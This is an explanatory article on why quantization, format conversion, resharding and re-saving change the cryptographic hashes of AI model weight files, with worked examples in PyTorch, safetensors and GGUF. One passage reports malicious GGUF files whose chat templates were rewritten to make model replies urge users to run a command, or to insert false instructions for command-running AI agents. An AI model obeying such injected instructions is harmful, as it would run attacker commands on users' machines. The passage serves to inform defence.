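# Why quantization, format conversion and re-serialization break exact hash matching of model weight files

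## What a file hash identifies and what a weight file contains

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers the model has learned, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. The weights are stored in ordinary files, often many gigabytes long. People usually identify an exact file by its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from every byte of the file. Download tools compare these hashes, and hosting platforms keep lists of them. But a hash identifies one exact sequence of bytes, and people usually care more about the model than its exact bytes. Saving the model again with different software, converting it to another format or compressing it to fit on a laptop preserves most of what matters about it, but can produce a file with a different hash.

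### Cryptographic hashes

A hash function takes a message, which can be any string of bits, such as a weight file, and returns a digest of fixed length. The usual function for files is SHA-256, one of several defined in the *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). SHA-256 accepts any message shorter than 2^64 bits, about 2.3 million terabytes, and returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. It uses no key and no randomness, so the same bytes give the same digest on any machine at any time.

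The algorithm processes the file in a single pass. It pads the file to a multiple of 512 bits, splits it into 512-bit blocks and starts with eight fixed 32-bit words. It mixes each block into these words using bit rotations, logical operations and addition modulo 2^32, then uses the updated words to process the next block. The eight words left after the last block are the digest. A 5-gigabyte file has about 78 million blocks. If a single bit differs in the thousandth block, the eight words differ in many places after that block, and every later block mixes the difference further.

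NIST calls the algorithm secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a message that has a given digest, or to find two different messages that share one. Nobody can therefore feasibly craft a second file to match the digest of an existing file. The chance that any two of n different files share a digest by accident is roughly n²/2^257, or about 4 in 10^60 for a billion files. In practice, two files with the same digest can be treated as identical.

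A mismatch is far less informative than a match. Under the standard, any change to a message will very probably produce a different digest, but the digest does not measure the size of the change. The digests of two nearly identical files must look like two random strings, because if similar files had similar digests, someone could approach a target digest through small edits, and the search that NIST calls infeasible would become easy.

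A small incident on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, shows what this is like in practice. A user, cathie, in *Inconsistent version and branch*, described a colleague who could not run what both had taken for the same file of Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, though it ran perfectly for cathie. The SHA-256 digests of the two files were these:

```
1cd9a9df07350196623f93bf4829cf228959e07ad32f787b8fdd7f5956f5b9de
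8a83c7fb9049a9b2e92266fa7ad04933bb53aa1e85136b7b30f1b8000ff2edef
```

The strings agree in 4 of their 64 positions, which is the average for two random strings of hexadecimal digits (64/16 = 4). Neither colleague could have told from the digests alone whether the files differed in one stray label or in every weight. But by typing the digest into a search engine, cathie found the same string on a branch of the model's repository (a parallel version of its files) that the model page did not show.

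### What a weight file holds

A neural network computes its output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that it multiplies by and adds in those operations. Together with the architecture, which is the fixed sequence of operations, the weights determine what the model computes. Software groups the weights into named arrays called tensors, such as the matrix for one layer.

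PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2017), part of the documentation of a library that developers commonly use to build and train models, includes a toy model with thirteen weights in four named tensors. The tensor `l0.weight` has eight numbers in two rows of four, starting with 0.1400 and 0.4563. The others are `l0.bias` (0.0300 and −0.1316), `l1.weight` (0.6533 and 0.3413) and `l1.bias` (−0.1112). The model multiplies four input numbers by `l0.weight` and adds `l0.bias` to get two intermediate numbers. It replaces any negative one with zero, then combines the two into a single output using `l1.weight` and `l1.bias`. A language model has a more elaborate structure and billions of weights, but they are also stored in named tensors.

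A number type defines how each weight is encoded in bits. FP32 uses 32 bits per weight. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 but divide them differently between range and precision. The number 0.4563 therefore has a different bit pattern in each of the three types, and rounding to either 16-bit type also changes the value slightly. Quantization reduces precision further by storing weights as low-precision codes plus scale factors shared by a group of weights. ggml's *gguf.md*, the specification of a file format for running models with the ggml software library, lists 32 number types, 24 of which are quantized.

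A weight file contains metadata as well as tensors. To read the file, a program needs the tensors' names, shapes and number types, and the offset at which each tensor's data begins. Other entries do not affect the model's arithmetic, such as the ggml specification's standard fields for the model's author, its licence and the person who quantized it. A file hash covers all of this metadata, so correcting a misspelt author's name changes the digest as completely as retraining the model would.

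Programmers call it serialization when software writes tensors and their descriptions out as the bytes of a file. Three formats are common.

- A PyTorch checkpoint, usually with the extension .pt or .pth, is a zip archive in which the tensor data sit apart from a "pickle", Python's general-purpose format for saving objects.
- Loading a pickle can run arbitrary code, and PyTorch's *Safetensors* gives that danger as the reason Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to replace it. A safetensors file, as Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* lays it out, has a readable header, with room for optional free text, followed by the raw numbers.
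- GGUF packs the weights, the metadata and the tokeniser data (the tables for cutting text into the units a model reads) into one self-contained file meant for consumer hardware. PRONOM's *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in the UK National Archives' register of file formats, dates it to August 2023 and credits the llama.cpp project.

Developers typically build a model in PyTorch or a similar framework and then convert it to GGUF. Under the GGUF specification, the tensor data in the converted file "should be close or identical" to the original's, with differences allowed for quantization. Two GGUF files made from the same checkpoint can therefore both conform to the specification even if one holds the checkpoint's exact values and the other holds coarsely rounded ones.

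Software splits large models into several files, called shards, so a model saved this way has no single file hash. Hugging Face's *Instantiate a big model* uses BioMistral-7B, a biomedical language model, as an example. Saved with a limit of 5 GB per file, the model becomes six safetensors files and an index that maps each tensor to the file holding it. The index lists a total size of 28,966,928,384 bytes, or about 7.24 billion weights at four bytes each. The folder also contains two small configuration files, which brings the total to nine files, each with its own hash.

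### Why people match weight files

The oldest use of a file hash is checking a download. Hugging Face's repository metadata includes a SHA-256 digest for a weight file, and a downloader such as *hf-fetch-model 0.9.3* computes the digest of the downloaded file and returns an error if the two differ. The user wants an exact match here because a truncated or altered file should fail. The check does not protect against someone who can replace both the file and its listed digest.

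A digest is also a good search key for someone who wants to know which model an unlabelled weight file contains, or where else the file has appeared, but the tools for this search are limited. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Model File Lookup by SHA256 Hash*, Triskel Data Deterministic AI replied to such a request that the site has no public lookup by SHA-256, and offered a short script that hashes every file in a local folder and builds an index from digest to location. Such an index finds only exact copies of files its owner already has, so it can help tidy a disk but is little help in tracing a model across the internet.

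Platforms can also use a list of hashes to recognise a removed model if someone uploads it again, which takes little computation. The best-documented examples concern models that people have tuned to produce child sexual abuse material. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), written for the child-safety organisation Thorn, collects AI companies' accounts of such measures. Civitai, which hosts other people's generative models, said that it removes models it has verified as problematic after user reports, adds them to an internal hashlist that blocks later uploads of the same model, and checks daily for further copies among the models it already hosts. It reported retroactively removing 258 models tuned for this purpose and preventing 380 upload attempts.

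Thorn did not audit those figures, and they do not separate what the hashlist caught from what moderators or other checks caught. They are also hard to reconcile with earlier ones. In a summary of the companies' previous reports, Thorn (2025) gives more than 400 prevented uploads by October 2024. The later total is lower, although it supposedly starts from the day Civitai joined the scheme. Civitai may have changed how it counts.

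Invoke, which makes image-generation software, checks uploads against Thorn's hashlist of models and blocks any matches. According to Portnoff and Simpson, the company had blocked no uploads and removed no models this way, and concluded that no user of its hosted service had ever tried to upload a listed model. That may well be right, but if the list holds file hashes, Invoke would also have found no matches if users had uploaded listed models after saving them again in another form.

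Language models raise the same difficulty. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported in November that the site had taken down a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive cyber use. Other "abliterated" versions, which someone had modified to remove the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, stayed up, including one from the same uploader. A platform that blocked the hashes of the removed files would stop anyone from posting those files again. It would not block the related models, and whether it should depends on what counts as the same model.

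### Four senses of "the same model"

People use the phrase in at least four senses, and much of the confusion over hash matching comes from sliding between them.

| Sense | What the two models share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same file | Every byte | A completed download and the file on the server |
| Same values | Every weight in every tensor, whatever file it sits in | A PyTorch checkpoint and a safetensors file that someone saved from it |
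| Same function | The output for every input, in exact arithmetic | The thirteen-weight model above and a copy with its two intermediate numbers in the opposite order |
| Same origin | A chain of copying, conversion or further training that leads back to one source | GLM-5.3 and an abliterated GLM-5.3 |

A file hash tests only whether two files are identical. If their digests match, the files hold the same values, and with the same architecture and settings those values compute the same function. However, different values can compute the same function, and files with different digests can hold the same values.

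The PyTorch toy model has the same thirteen numbers whether it is saved as a checkpoint or as a safetensors file, but the digests differ because the checkpoint is a zip archive and the safetensors file starts with a header. Reordering the model's intermediate numbers changes the digest again. The two rows of `l0.weight` trade places, `l0.bias` becomes −0.1316 and 0.0300, and `l1.weight` becomes 0.3413 and 0.6533. Ten or more of the thirteen stored values have moved, yet the model adds up the same products as before and returns the same output for every input. An abliterated model computes a different function, because abliteration is meant to change the model's behaviour. It is still descended from the original, since most of what it can do comes from the original's training.

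In each of these cases the two digests look as unrelated as those of two models with nothing in common. That is harmless when checking whether a download arrived intact. But a moderator enforcing a takedown nearly always needs to know what a model does or where it came from, and a mismatch doesn't settle either question.

The gap is widest for quantized copies. People often run these because the original may not fit in their computer's memory. A quantized copy has different bytes and values from the original and, as a rule, slightly different outputs, so it is strictly the same model in only one of the four senses, its origin.

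## Re-serialization: the same numbers written as different bytes

Re-serialization means loading a model from a file and saving it again without changing any weight. The new file often has a different hash from the old one. In the PyTorch forum thread *Why does the hash value of models change everytime I save it?*, a user describes loading an image generator from `netG.pth` twice and saving the two copies as `netG_1.pth` and `netG_2.pth`. MD5, an older hash function than SHA-256, gave a different digest for each of the three files.

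The same weights can be saved as different bytes because a weight file records more than the weights. Some of its bytes depend on the software version, the order in which a program listed the tensors, or text that someone typed in. PyTorch checkpoints, safetensors files and GGUF files allow such differences in different places.

### PyTorch checkpoints

According to PyTorch's documentation, a checkpoint's zip archive contains a pickle named `data.pkl`, a folder named `data`, and records of the format version and the byte order of the machine that saved it. The `data` folder holds the tensors' numbers in blocks that PyTorch calls storages. The pickle describes each tensor and gives the key of the storage it uses.

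PyTorch separates tensors from storages, the blocks of numbers behind them, because several tensors can share one storage. A matrix and its transpose, for example, are the same block read in two different orders. When `torch.save` writes such a pair, it stores the block once and gives both tensors the same key. In older versions, this key came from `_cdata`, an internal identifier tied to the object's location in memory. Reloading a model usually puts it at a different location, so saving it again produced a different key and therefore a different file digest.

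PyTorch's developers fixed this with pull request 57536, *Ensure torch.save() deterministic output*, which made the key independent of the run. The problem mattered to people who use tools such as DVC to rerun parts of a machine-learning pipeline and expect unchanged inputs to produce an identical file. The first test in the pull request creates a tensor containing the number 1, saves it five times under the same name and compares the SHA-256 digests. With the old code, the digests differed and the test failed. With the new code, two runs both gave a digest starting with `600a83cb`. A second test saves a small model with random initial weights that are the same in every run. Its MD5 digest began with `92dca4` in one run of the old code and `de3cb9` in the next, but with `dba75f` in both runs of the new code.

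The third test, on shared storage, saves a matrix of a million numbers on its own, then again together with its transpose and a version reshaped into a single column. Both files are 3.8 MB because each holds one copy of the numbers. Their digests differ, in part because the second file's pickle describes three tensors. Giving each tensor its own copy of the numbers before saving would make the second file about three times as large without changing any tensor values.

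The matching digests in the first two tests come from files with the same name, saved by the same version of PyTorch, and both conditions still matter. `torch.save` names the top folder of the archive after the file it is writing, so `netG_1.pth` contains a record called `netG_1/data.pkl` and `netG_2.pth` contains `netG_2/data.pkl`. The forum user's two copies would therefore have different digests even today. Renaming a finished file doesn't change its digest, because the name inside the archive stays the same.

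PyTorch 2.1 added the byte-order record, so re-saving a checkpoint from an earlier version in 2.1 or later changes its digest. Newer versions also store a serialization ID, a short fingerprint computed from the names and checksums of the other records. The ID isn't random, so it does not by itself make two otherwise identical saves differ, but older files lack it.

The pickle also preserves the order in which a program listed the tensors and anything else the program saved with them, such as a count of training steps. Some programs bypass `torch.save` and pickle tensors directly. In another forum thread, *Serialiazation of state_dict changes after loading into new model instance*, a user directly pickled a model with one weight, then a second model that held a copy of that weight. Both weights were −0.30337071418762207, but the checksums of the two pickles were `4806e6b6` and `e2881422`.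 The pull request tests only `torch.save`, so programs that pickle tensors directly may still produce different bytes each time.

### Safetensors files

A safetensors file has a much simpler layout. The first 8 bytes give the length of a JSON header, which lists each tensor's name, number type and shape, and where its data begin and end. The rest of the file is tensor data. The format uses no pickle, no archive and no key that depends on the computer's memory.

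The safetensors library also removes some variation when it writes a file. In version 0.7.0, the code in *tensor.rs* sorts the tensors by number type and then by name, and adds spaces to the header until its length is a multiple of 8. Two people who use this version to save the same tensors under the same names get the same tensor order, even if their programs listed them in different orders.

The reader accepts tensors in any order, not just the order the current writer uses, because older versions of the library sorted them by name alone or not at all. Saving an old file again with a newer version can therefore rearrange gigabytes of data without changing a single weight. The order stays the same if the older version sorted by name and all the tensors have the same number type, because the newer version then also sorts them by name.

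Spaces in the header can also change a file's bytes without changing its tensors. Hugging Face's format description allows spaces after the header text, and the reader only requires the whole header to stay within 100 million bytes. A header with 162 characters of text could therefore be padded to nearly 100 million different lengths, each giving a valid file with a different digest. Since version 0.8.0, the reader has also explicitly accepted spaces before the text, according to the release notes copied into Dependabot's *Bump safetensors from 0.7.0 to 0.8.0* (2026). The developers want to leave room for future files that align their data with the operating system's memory pages.

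The header can also hold free text, stored as key-value pairs under the name `__metadata__`. The library can write these pairs in a different order each time it saves, which changes the file's bytes. In *Metadata written in random order*, karl3wm used version 0.5.3 to save the same sixteen pairs twice, with keys from 0 to 15 and no tensors. The keys began 11, 13, 5, 2 in the first file and 6, 2, 3, 12 in the second. Sixteen pairs can appear in about 21 trillion orders, so two saves will almost never match. karl3wm noted that anyone who wanted identical files had to build them by hand instead of using the library.

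The order varies because the library keeps the pairs in a HashMap, a Rust data structure whose order depends on random numbers drawn as the program runs. antimora (2025) proposed replacing it with a BTreeMap, which keeps its keys sorted. The proposal was mainly meant to stop a clash between versions of another software package, and antimora mentioned the stable order only as a bonus. Narsil, one of the library's developers, objected to changing the public interface for that purpose.

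Version 0.7.0 came out the following month and still uses a HashMap. Version 0.8.0, from June 2026, is the newest stable version on the library's package page (Patry, Georges and De Kok). The highlights of its release notes do not mention metadata order, so the order is probably still random.

Many safetensors files hold only one metadata pair, so its order cannot vary. That pair records that the tensors came from PyTorch. Loading such a file and saving it again with the safetensors version that wrote it should reproduce it byte for byte, if the program passes the pair along. A re-saved safetensors file may therefore keep its old hash, but nobody can count on that without knowing which software wrote the original.

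### GGUF files

A GGUF file begins with the letters GGUF, a version number and counts of the tensors and metadata entries. The metadata entries come next, followed by a table of tensors, padding and the tensor data.

The ggml specification requires only a few metadata entries and recommends others, such as the model's web address, tags and a free-form description. Two conversion programs can therefore write different sets of entries for the same weights. One optional field holds a universally unique identifier for the model, and a program that generated a new identifier at every save would give every save a new digest.

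Padding can also vary. Each tensor's data must start at a multiple of the file's alignment, which is 32 bytes unless the metadata give another multiple of 8, and zero bytes fill the gaps. In the thirteen-weight model from PyTorch's documentation, `l0.bias` takes up 8 bytes in FP32. If another tensor follows it, the gap is 24 bytes with an alignment of 32 and 56 bytes with an alignment of 64. A file can also state the default alignment of 32 or omit it, which changes the file's bytes but not how programs treat it.

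Changing the byte order can change nearly the whole file. Most computers store the lowest-order byte of a number first (little-endian), while big-endian machines store the highest-order byte first. The first weight of `l0.weight`, 0.14, is `29 5c 0f 3e` in little-endian FP32 and `3e 0f 5c 29` in big-endian. GGUF allows both, and a big-endian file also reverses the bytes of its metadata numbers. The GGUF specification gives no way to tell from the file which order it uses. Safetensors allows only little-endian numbers, so its files don't vary in this way.

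### Bytes after the last tensor

Programs that run GGUF models, such as llama.cpp and LM Studio, find each tensor through the table and read only the bytes it points to. They ignore any extra bytes after the last tensor, so adding some changes the file hash but not how the model loads or behaves.

Attackers have used this space to distribute malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), a post on the security site Malspark, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. The scan found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. Two of them, from a campaign Düzgün calls Mir2k, had data after the last tensor containing a Windows program that gives an attacker remote access to the computer.

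Loading the model does not start the hidden program, so the attacker used the chat template to get users to start it themselves. The chat template is a small program in the metadata that assembles the model's input before each reply. On 26 November the attacker rewrote the templates in both files so that the model's replies would include a request to run a command that unpacks the hidden program. A second attacker used templates to insert false instructions into conversations, targeting AI agents that can run commands on a computer. An edit to the metadata can therefore be harmful even when every weight stays the same, because it can change the model's input.

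File hashes gave limited protection here. A user who checked the download against the digest on Hugging Face would have found a match, because the platform was serving the malicious file. A blocklist with the digests of the two Mir2k files as first uploaded would have stopped exact copies but missed the more dangerous versions, which had rewritten templates.

Düzgün's open-source tool, gguf-radar, detects such templates and hidden bytes and can rebuild a clean GGUF file with the same weights. The rebuilt file lacks the appended program, so its digest differs from that of the tampered file. If the attacker started from someone else's clean file, the rebuilt file would match that original only if the tool reproduced every metadata entry and every byte of padding.

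Safetensors does not allow such a tail. Its reader rejects a file unless the sizes of the length field, header and tensor data add up to the file's size. It also requires each tensor to start exactly where the previous one ended.

Earlier versions of the safetensors library were less strict. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that an attacker could append arbitrary data to a safetensors file without making it invalid. The auditors worried that a file could be valid in two formats at once, such as safetensors and zip, and that two programs could then interpret it differently. One digest could then stand for two different models, which is the opposite of the usual problem with file hashes.

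### A worked example with two tensors

Suppose someone saves two tensors from the thirteen-weight model, `l0.bias` and `l0.weight`, as FP32 numbers with safetensors 0.7.0, and includes the author's name as metadata. The header text looks like this:

```
{"__metadata__":{"author":"Ana Lopes"},"l0.bias":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,8]},"l0.weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,4],"data_offsets":[8,40]}}
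```

The header text has 162 characters, and the writer adds 6 spaces to reach 168, a multiple of 8. The 8-byte length field before it and the 40 bytes of weights after it bring the file to 216 bytes. The offsets in the header count from the start of the tensor data, so they stay the same if the header grows.

The owner then corrects the author's name to Lopez, which changes only the byte at position 43, counting from zero. The digest still changes completely, because that byte is in the first of the file's four 64-byte blocks and affects how SHA-256 processes the other three.

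A longer edit also moves the weights. If the owner changes the entry to "Ana Lopez, Porto", the text grows by 7 characters, one more than the 6 spaces can absorb. The header grows to 176 bytes, the length field changes to match, and all 40 bytes of weights move 8 bytes later in the file. In a real model, many gigabytes would move. mmapped.blog's *Transposing tensor files* proposes moving the metadata to fix some minor flaws in the format. Putting the metadata after the tensor data would keep the weights in place during such an edit, but the file hash would still change.

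Finally, suppose the owner goes back to the plain "Ana Lopez" and splits the file into two shards with one tensor each. Each shard has its own length field and header, and both repeat the author's name. In the second shard, the offsets of `l0.weight` change from 8 and 40 to 0 and 32, because no other tensor comes before it.

| File | Header text + spaces | Position of `l0.bias` data | Position of `l0.weight` data | File size |
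| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 162 + 6 | 176–183 | 184–215 | 216 bytes |
| Name corrected | 162 + 6 | 176–183 | 184–215 | 216 bytes |
| City added | 169 + 7 | 184–191 | 192–223 | 224 bytes |
| First shard | 98 + 6 | 112–119 | none | 120 bytes |
| Second shard | 103 + 1 | none | 112–143 | 144 bytes |

The five files all have different digests, but the 8 bytes of `l0.bias` and the 32 bytes of `l0.weight` are the same wherever they appear. A hash of each tensor's data alone would therefore not have changed.

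### Resharding

People reshard models to keep each file below a size limit, for example. The splitting program typically goes through the tensors in order. onnx-safetensors' *Source code for onnx_safetensors._safetensors_io*, part of a tool for storing the weights of ONNX models, adds tensors to the current shard until the next one would push it over the limit, then starts a new shard. A tensor larger than the limit gets its own shard.

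The cuts therefore depend on the limit and the order of the tensors. Take four tensors of 3, 2, 2 and 3 GB. With a limit of 5 GB, the program puts the first two in one shard and the last two in another. With a limit of 7 GB, it puts the first three together and the fourth alone. The two versions have no shard in common, so the digests of one would not match any file of the other. BioMistral-7B, which takes up six files at a limit of 5 GB, would need at least three at a limit of 10 GB, and most or all of its old digests would stop matching.

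The digests of the two shards can't be combined into the digest of the original file. One reason is that the original digest covers the original file's header, which neither shard contains. Each shard has its own header instead.

Even if someone cut the file in two without adding anything, the digests of the halves could not be combined into the digest of the whole. SHA-256 starts every file from the same eight fixed words, but when it processes the whole file, it reaches the second half with eight words that depend on everything in the first half. Hashing the second half as a separate file is therefore a different calculation. Redoing it from the words left by the first half requires the actual bytes of the second half, because its 256-bit digest does not contain enough information.

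The only way to get the old digest from the shards is to rebuild the old file exactly and hash it. In the two-tensor example, merging the shards with the same version of the library puts the tensors back in their old order and restores the header, including its 6 spaces, so the merged file has the same digest as the old one. If the metadata had contained sixteen pairs instead of one, the shards would still hold all the text but would not show its original order, and a merged file would have about a 1 in 21 trillion chance of matching.

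## Format conversion: renamed, rearranged and re-encoded tensors

Re-serialization usually leaves each tensor's bytes unchanged, but converting a model to another format often changes them, because the program that will run the converted model may need the tensors arranged differently or stored in a different number type. The llama.cpp script that converts safetensors models to GGUF files can make both changes even when the user asks for no quantization.

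### What the converter does to each tensor

Zeeklog's *使用 LLaMA-Factory 微调 Qwen2.5 模型,并转换为 GGUF 格式部署*, a Chinese tutorial on tuning and deploying a language model, reproduces part of the script's log for Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba. The script read four safetensors shards and wrote a GGUF file. Four of the tensors changed like this:

| Tensor | Name in safetensors | Name in GGUF | Number type |
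| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input embeddings | `model.embed_tokens.weight` | `token_embd.weight` | BF16 to FP16 |
| Output matrix | `lm_head.weight` | `output.weight` | BF16 to FP16 |
| First layer's normalisation | `model.layers.0.input_layernorm.weight` | `blk.0.attn_norm.weight` | BF16 to FP32 |
| A first-layer matrix | `model.layers.0.mlp.down_proj.weight` | `blk.0.ffn_down.weight` | BF16 to FP16 |

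All four have new names and new bytes. The matrices stayed the same size, since BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits per weight, but the normalisation tensor doubled from 7,168 bytes to 14,336. This increase is tiny compared with the output matrix, which takes up more than a gigabyte. According to a comment in a 2024 version of llama.cpp's *convert-hf-to-gguf.py*, the larger type is needed because most of the project's code for one-dimensional tensors handles only FP32. The 16-bit output of an older script in the Debian software archive is labelled "MostlyF16" for the same reason.

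Users can choose FP32, FP16 or BF16 for the large matrices, so the same model has at least three legitimate unquantized GGUF versions. The 2024 script also has an automatic setting that uses FP16 if the first tensor is in FP16 and BF16 otherwise. This setting would round the matrices of an FP32 model, such as the copy of BioMistral-7B described earlier, to BF16.

The script also adds and removes tensors. It skips a few that llama.cpp doesn't need, such as a table of frequencies that software can recompute from the model's settings. Some versions of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, use one matrix for both input and output, and the script writes that matrix twice under different names.

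The 2024 script copies the name of the source folder into the GGUF file's metadata, so two people who convert the same model from folders with different names get files with different hashes.

The script labels the tokeniser by running it on a fixed test string and taking the SHA-256 digest of the result. The digest doesn't depend on how the tokeniser's files are laid out, but tokenisers that give the same result on the test string can't be told apart. MPT-7B and OLMo-1.7-7B, which come from different developers, have the same digest in the script's list. Because the script checks OLMo later and overwrites the earlier answer, it would label MPT-7B's tokeniser "olmo".

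### Rearranged rows

Models in the Llama family need another change. Their attention layers multiply each token's data by a query matrix and a key matrix, then compare the results to decide which earlier tokens matter. Before the comparison, the model rotates pairs of numbers in each result by an angle that depends on the token's position, to keep track of word order. Hugging Face's software pairs each number with the one half a block further on, while llama.cpp pairs neighbouring numbers for these models.

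The converter reorders the rows of the two matrices so that the right numbers end up next to each other. It does this separately for each attention head, a block of rows that the model uses together. If a head had eight rows, numbered 0 to 7, their new order would be 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7. Each row moves as a whole, and its weights keep their values.

llama.cpp's *convert : apply Q/K RoPE permutation in NVFP4 repack path*, a 2026 fix to the script, shows what happens without this step. The code for models already in NVFP4, a four-bit number type, had skipped it. A converted copy of TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion weights, produced gibberish. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 4,419. With the rows in the right order it fell to 43.9, almost the same as the 44.0 of a BF16 version.

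The broken file held the right numbers in an order that was wrong for llama.cpp but would have been correct for software that follows Hugging Face's convention. Whether a rearrangement preserves a model's function therefore depends on the program that reads the weights. Someone who converted an NVFP4 model before the fix also has a different file from someone who converted the same model after it.

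### Split, merged and stacked matrices

Some models pack a layer's query, key and value matrices into one tensor. (The value matrix produces the information that attention passes on.) For Baichuan, a Chinese language model, the 2024 script splits this tensor into equal thirds, reorders the rows of the query and key parts, and writes three tensors. BLOOM packs its rows head by head, with the query, key and value rows of the first head followed by those of the second. The script keeps BLOOM's rows in a single tensor but puts all the query rows first, then the key rows, then the value rows.

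Conversion can also merge tensors. JoursBleu (2026), in *model : add QKV weight fusion for LLaMA, Qwen2, and Qwen3*, proposed an option that merges each layer's query, key and value matrices into one, and a separate script that does the same to existing GGUF files. In a model with 32 layers, 96 matrices would become 32. llama.cpp would accept either version. A later release added such an option to the converter, according to 0dev's *llama.cpp Release b10830 Adds `--fuse-qkv` Flag for HF-to-GGUF Conversion*.

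Converters have far more tensors to merge in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. The safetensors version often stores each expert's matrices separately, and the converter stacks them into larger tensors. *Transformers v5 MoE Weight Loading*, part of the documentation for the VeOmni training library, describes a similar conversion. Each expert has three matrices, so a layer with 128 experts, for example, has 384, which the conversion combines into two tensors.

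A llama.cpp commit message records a bug that arose because two PyTorch operations, `stack` and `cat`, "don't do the same thing". When they join expert matrices of the same shape one after another, both can produce the same sequence of numbers. But `stack` adds a dimension that separates the experts, while `cat` makes one tall matrix. A hash of the numbers alone would be the same for both results, even though a program that expects one shape may fail on the other.

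The conversion rules also change over time. In early 2026, llama.cpp added an option to merge two of the matrices that belong to each expert. A change to llama.cpp's conversion of Mamba-2, an attention-free architecture, transposed two kinds of tensor and reshaped a third to save some work when the model runs. The developer warned in the commit message that this "breaks existing conversions" and was unsure whether it was a good idea. Anyone reproducing an old GGUF file therefore needs to know which version of the script made it and which options the user chose.

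llama.cpp's developers check new conversions by running both versions of a model and comparing their logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next token. Even these need not match exactly. The project's guide to model conversion warns that supported models can have small numerical differences that do not affect the quality of their text, and that the cause may lie in llama.cpp, the conversion script or the original software.

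### One number, three encodings

Changing the number type can alter every byte of a tensor even when every weight keeps its value. The three common types all divide a number's bits into a sign, an exponent and a fraction. For ordinary numbers, the value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − bias) × (1 + fraction / 2^f),

where f is the number of fraction bits. The bias, which lets the format represent numbers smaller than 1, is 127 for FP32 and BF16 and 15 for FP16.

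Take the weight 0.10009765625, which equals 2^−4 × (1 + 77/128). All three types can represent it exactly:

| Type | Sign | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Bytes in the file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BF16 | 0 | 01111011 | 1001101 | `CD 3D` |
| FP16 | 0 | 01011 | 1001101000 | `68 2E` |
| FP32 | 0 | 01111011 | 10011010000000000000000 | `00 00 CD 3D` |

The bytes look reversed because the files are little-endian. BF16 is the top half of FP32, so converting from BF16 to FP32 adds two zero bytes. FP16 has fewer exponent bits and more fraction bits than BF16, so apart from zero, only 2 and −2 have the same bit pattern in both. Even an exact conversion between BF16 and FP16 therefore changes nearly every weight's bytes.

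### Which casts lose information

Programmers call a change of number type a cast. Casting BF16 or FP16 to FP32 is exact, because FP32 has at least as many exponent bits and more fraction bits than either. Casting back to the original type returns the original weights.

Converting FP32 weights to a 16-bit format and back can change their bytes. The weight 0.14 from PyTorch's toy model has the FP32 bytes `29 5C 0F 3E`. In BF16 it becomes `0F 3E`, or 0.1396484375, an error of about 0.25%. In FP16 it becomes `7B 30`, or 0.1400146484375, an error of about 0.01%. Casting these back to FP32 gives `00 00 0F 3E` and `00 60 0F 3E`, neither of which matches the original. About 65,536 different FP32 numbers round to each ordinary BF16 number, and the BF16 file doesn't record which one it came from.

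Casting from FP16 to BF16 can also round a weight, since BF16 has three fewer fraction bits. When casting from BF16 to FP16, there are enough fraction bits, but the exponent range is narrower. The largest finite FP16 number is 65,504, so a BF16 weight of 65,536 would overflow. At the small end, FP16 can represent every BF16 number down to 2^−17, or about 0.0000076. Below that, some weights are rounded, and the very smallest become zero.

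Weights above 65,504 would be extraordinary in a language model, but tiny ones are common enough to affect exact matching. If a matrix's weights followed a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 3 in 10,000 would be smaller in magnitude than 2^−17, and FP16 would have to round roughly two-thirds of those. The first-layer `ffn_down` matrix in Qwen2.5 has about 68 million weights. If they followed this curve, casting the matrix to FP16 would change about 14,000 of them. The changes would be far too small to affect the model noticeably, but the matrix would still have a different hash from the original after being cast back to BF16.

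Converting a BF16 model to a GGUF file in FP32 or BF16 keeps the weights exactly, so they can be recovered later, while converting it to FP16 may lose a few values. The FP16 file would be the same size as the BF16 one, so file size can't be used to detect the loss.

### Lossless compression

Compression can change a whole file without changing any weights. General-purpose compression programs save little space on weights because the fraction bits look almost random. But the exponents are much more predictable. In the bell curve above, 4 of BF16's 256 possible exponent patterns would cover about 84% of the weights.

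Two compression methods designed for weights, ZipNN (2024) and DFloat11 (2025), take advantage of this. Both use Huffman coding, which gives more common patterns shorter codes. In the bell-curve example, the average exponent would need about 2.6 bits instead of 8. The sign and the seven fraction bits don't change, so the average weight shrinks by about a third, from 16 bits to between 10 and 11. DFloat11 is named for the roughly 11 bits it needs per weight.

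ZipNN mainly saves storage space and download time, and the user decompresses the model before running it. DFloat11 keeps the weights compressed in GPU memory and expands them as the model uses them. In both cases the recovered weights match the originals bit for bit.

The compressed file has its own hash, which can change with the compressor's version or settings. Compressing a complete safetensors file with ZipNN and then decompressing it gives the original file hash, because this restores the header along with the weights. DFloat11 recovers the tensors in memory, so getting the original hash would still require writing them to a file with exactly the original header and layout.

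### Which conversions someone can undo

A conversion is reversible if no two sets of weights produce the same result, but reversing it also requires knowing the rules it followed.

| Change | Can someone undo it exactly? | What they need to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New tensor names | Yes | The old name for each new one |
| Reordered query and key rows | Yes | The number of heads and the order used |
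| Split, merged or stacked matrices | Yes | The order and shapes of the parts |
| BF16 or FP16 to FP32 | Yes | The original number type |
| BF16 to FP16 | Only if every weight fits | The original number type |
| FP32 to BF16 or FP16 | Only if no weight needed rounding | That nothing was lost |
| Lossless compression | Yes | The compression method |
| Omitted tensors | Only if the settings determine them | How to recompute them |

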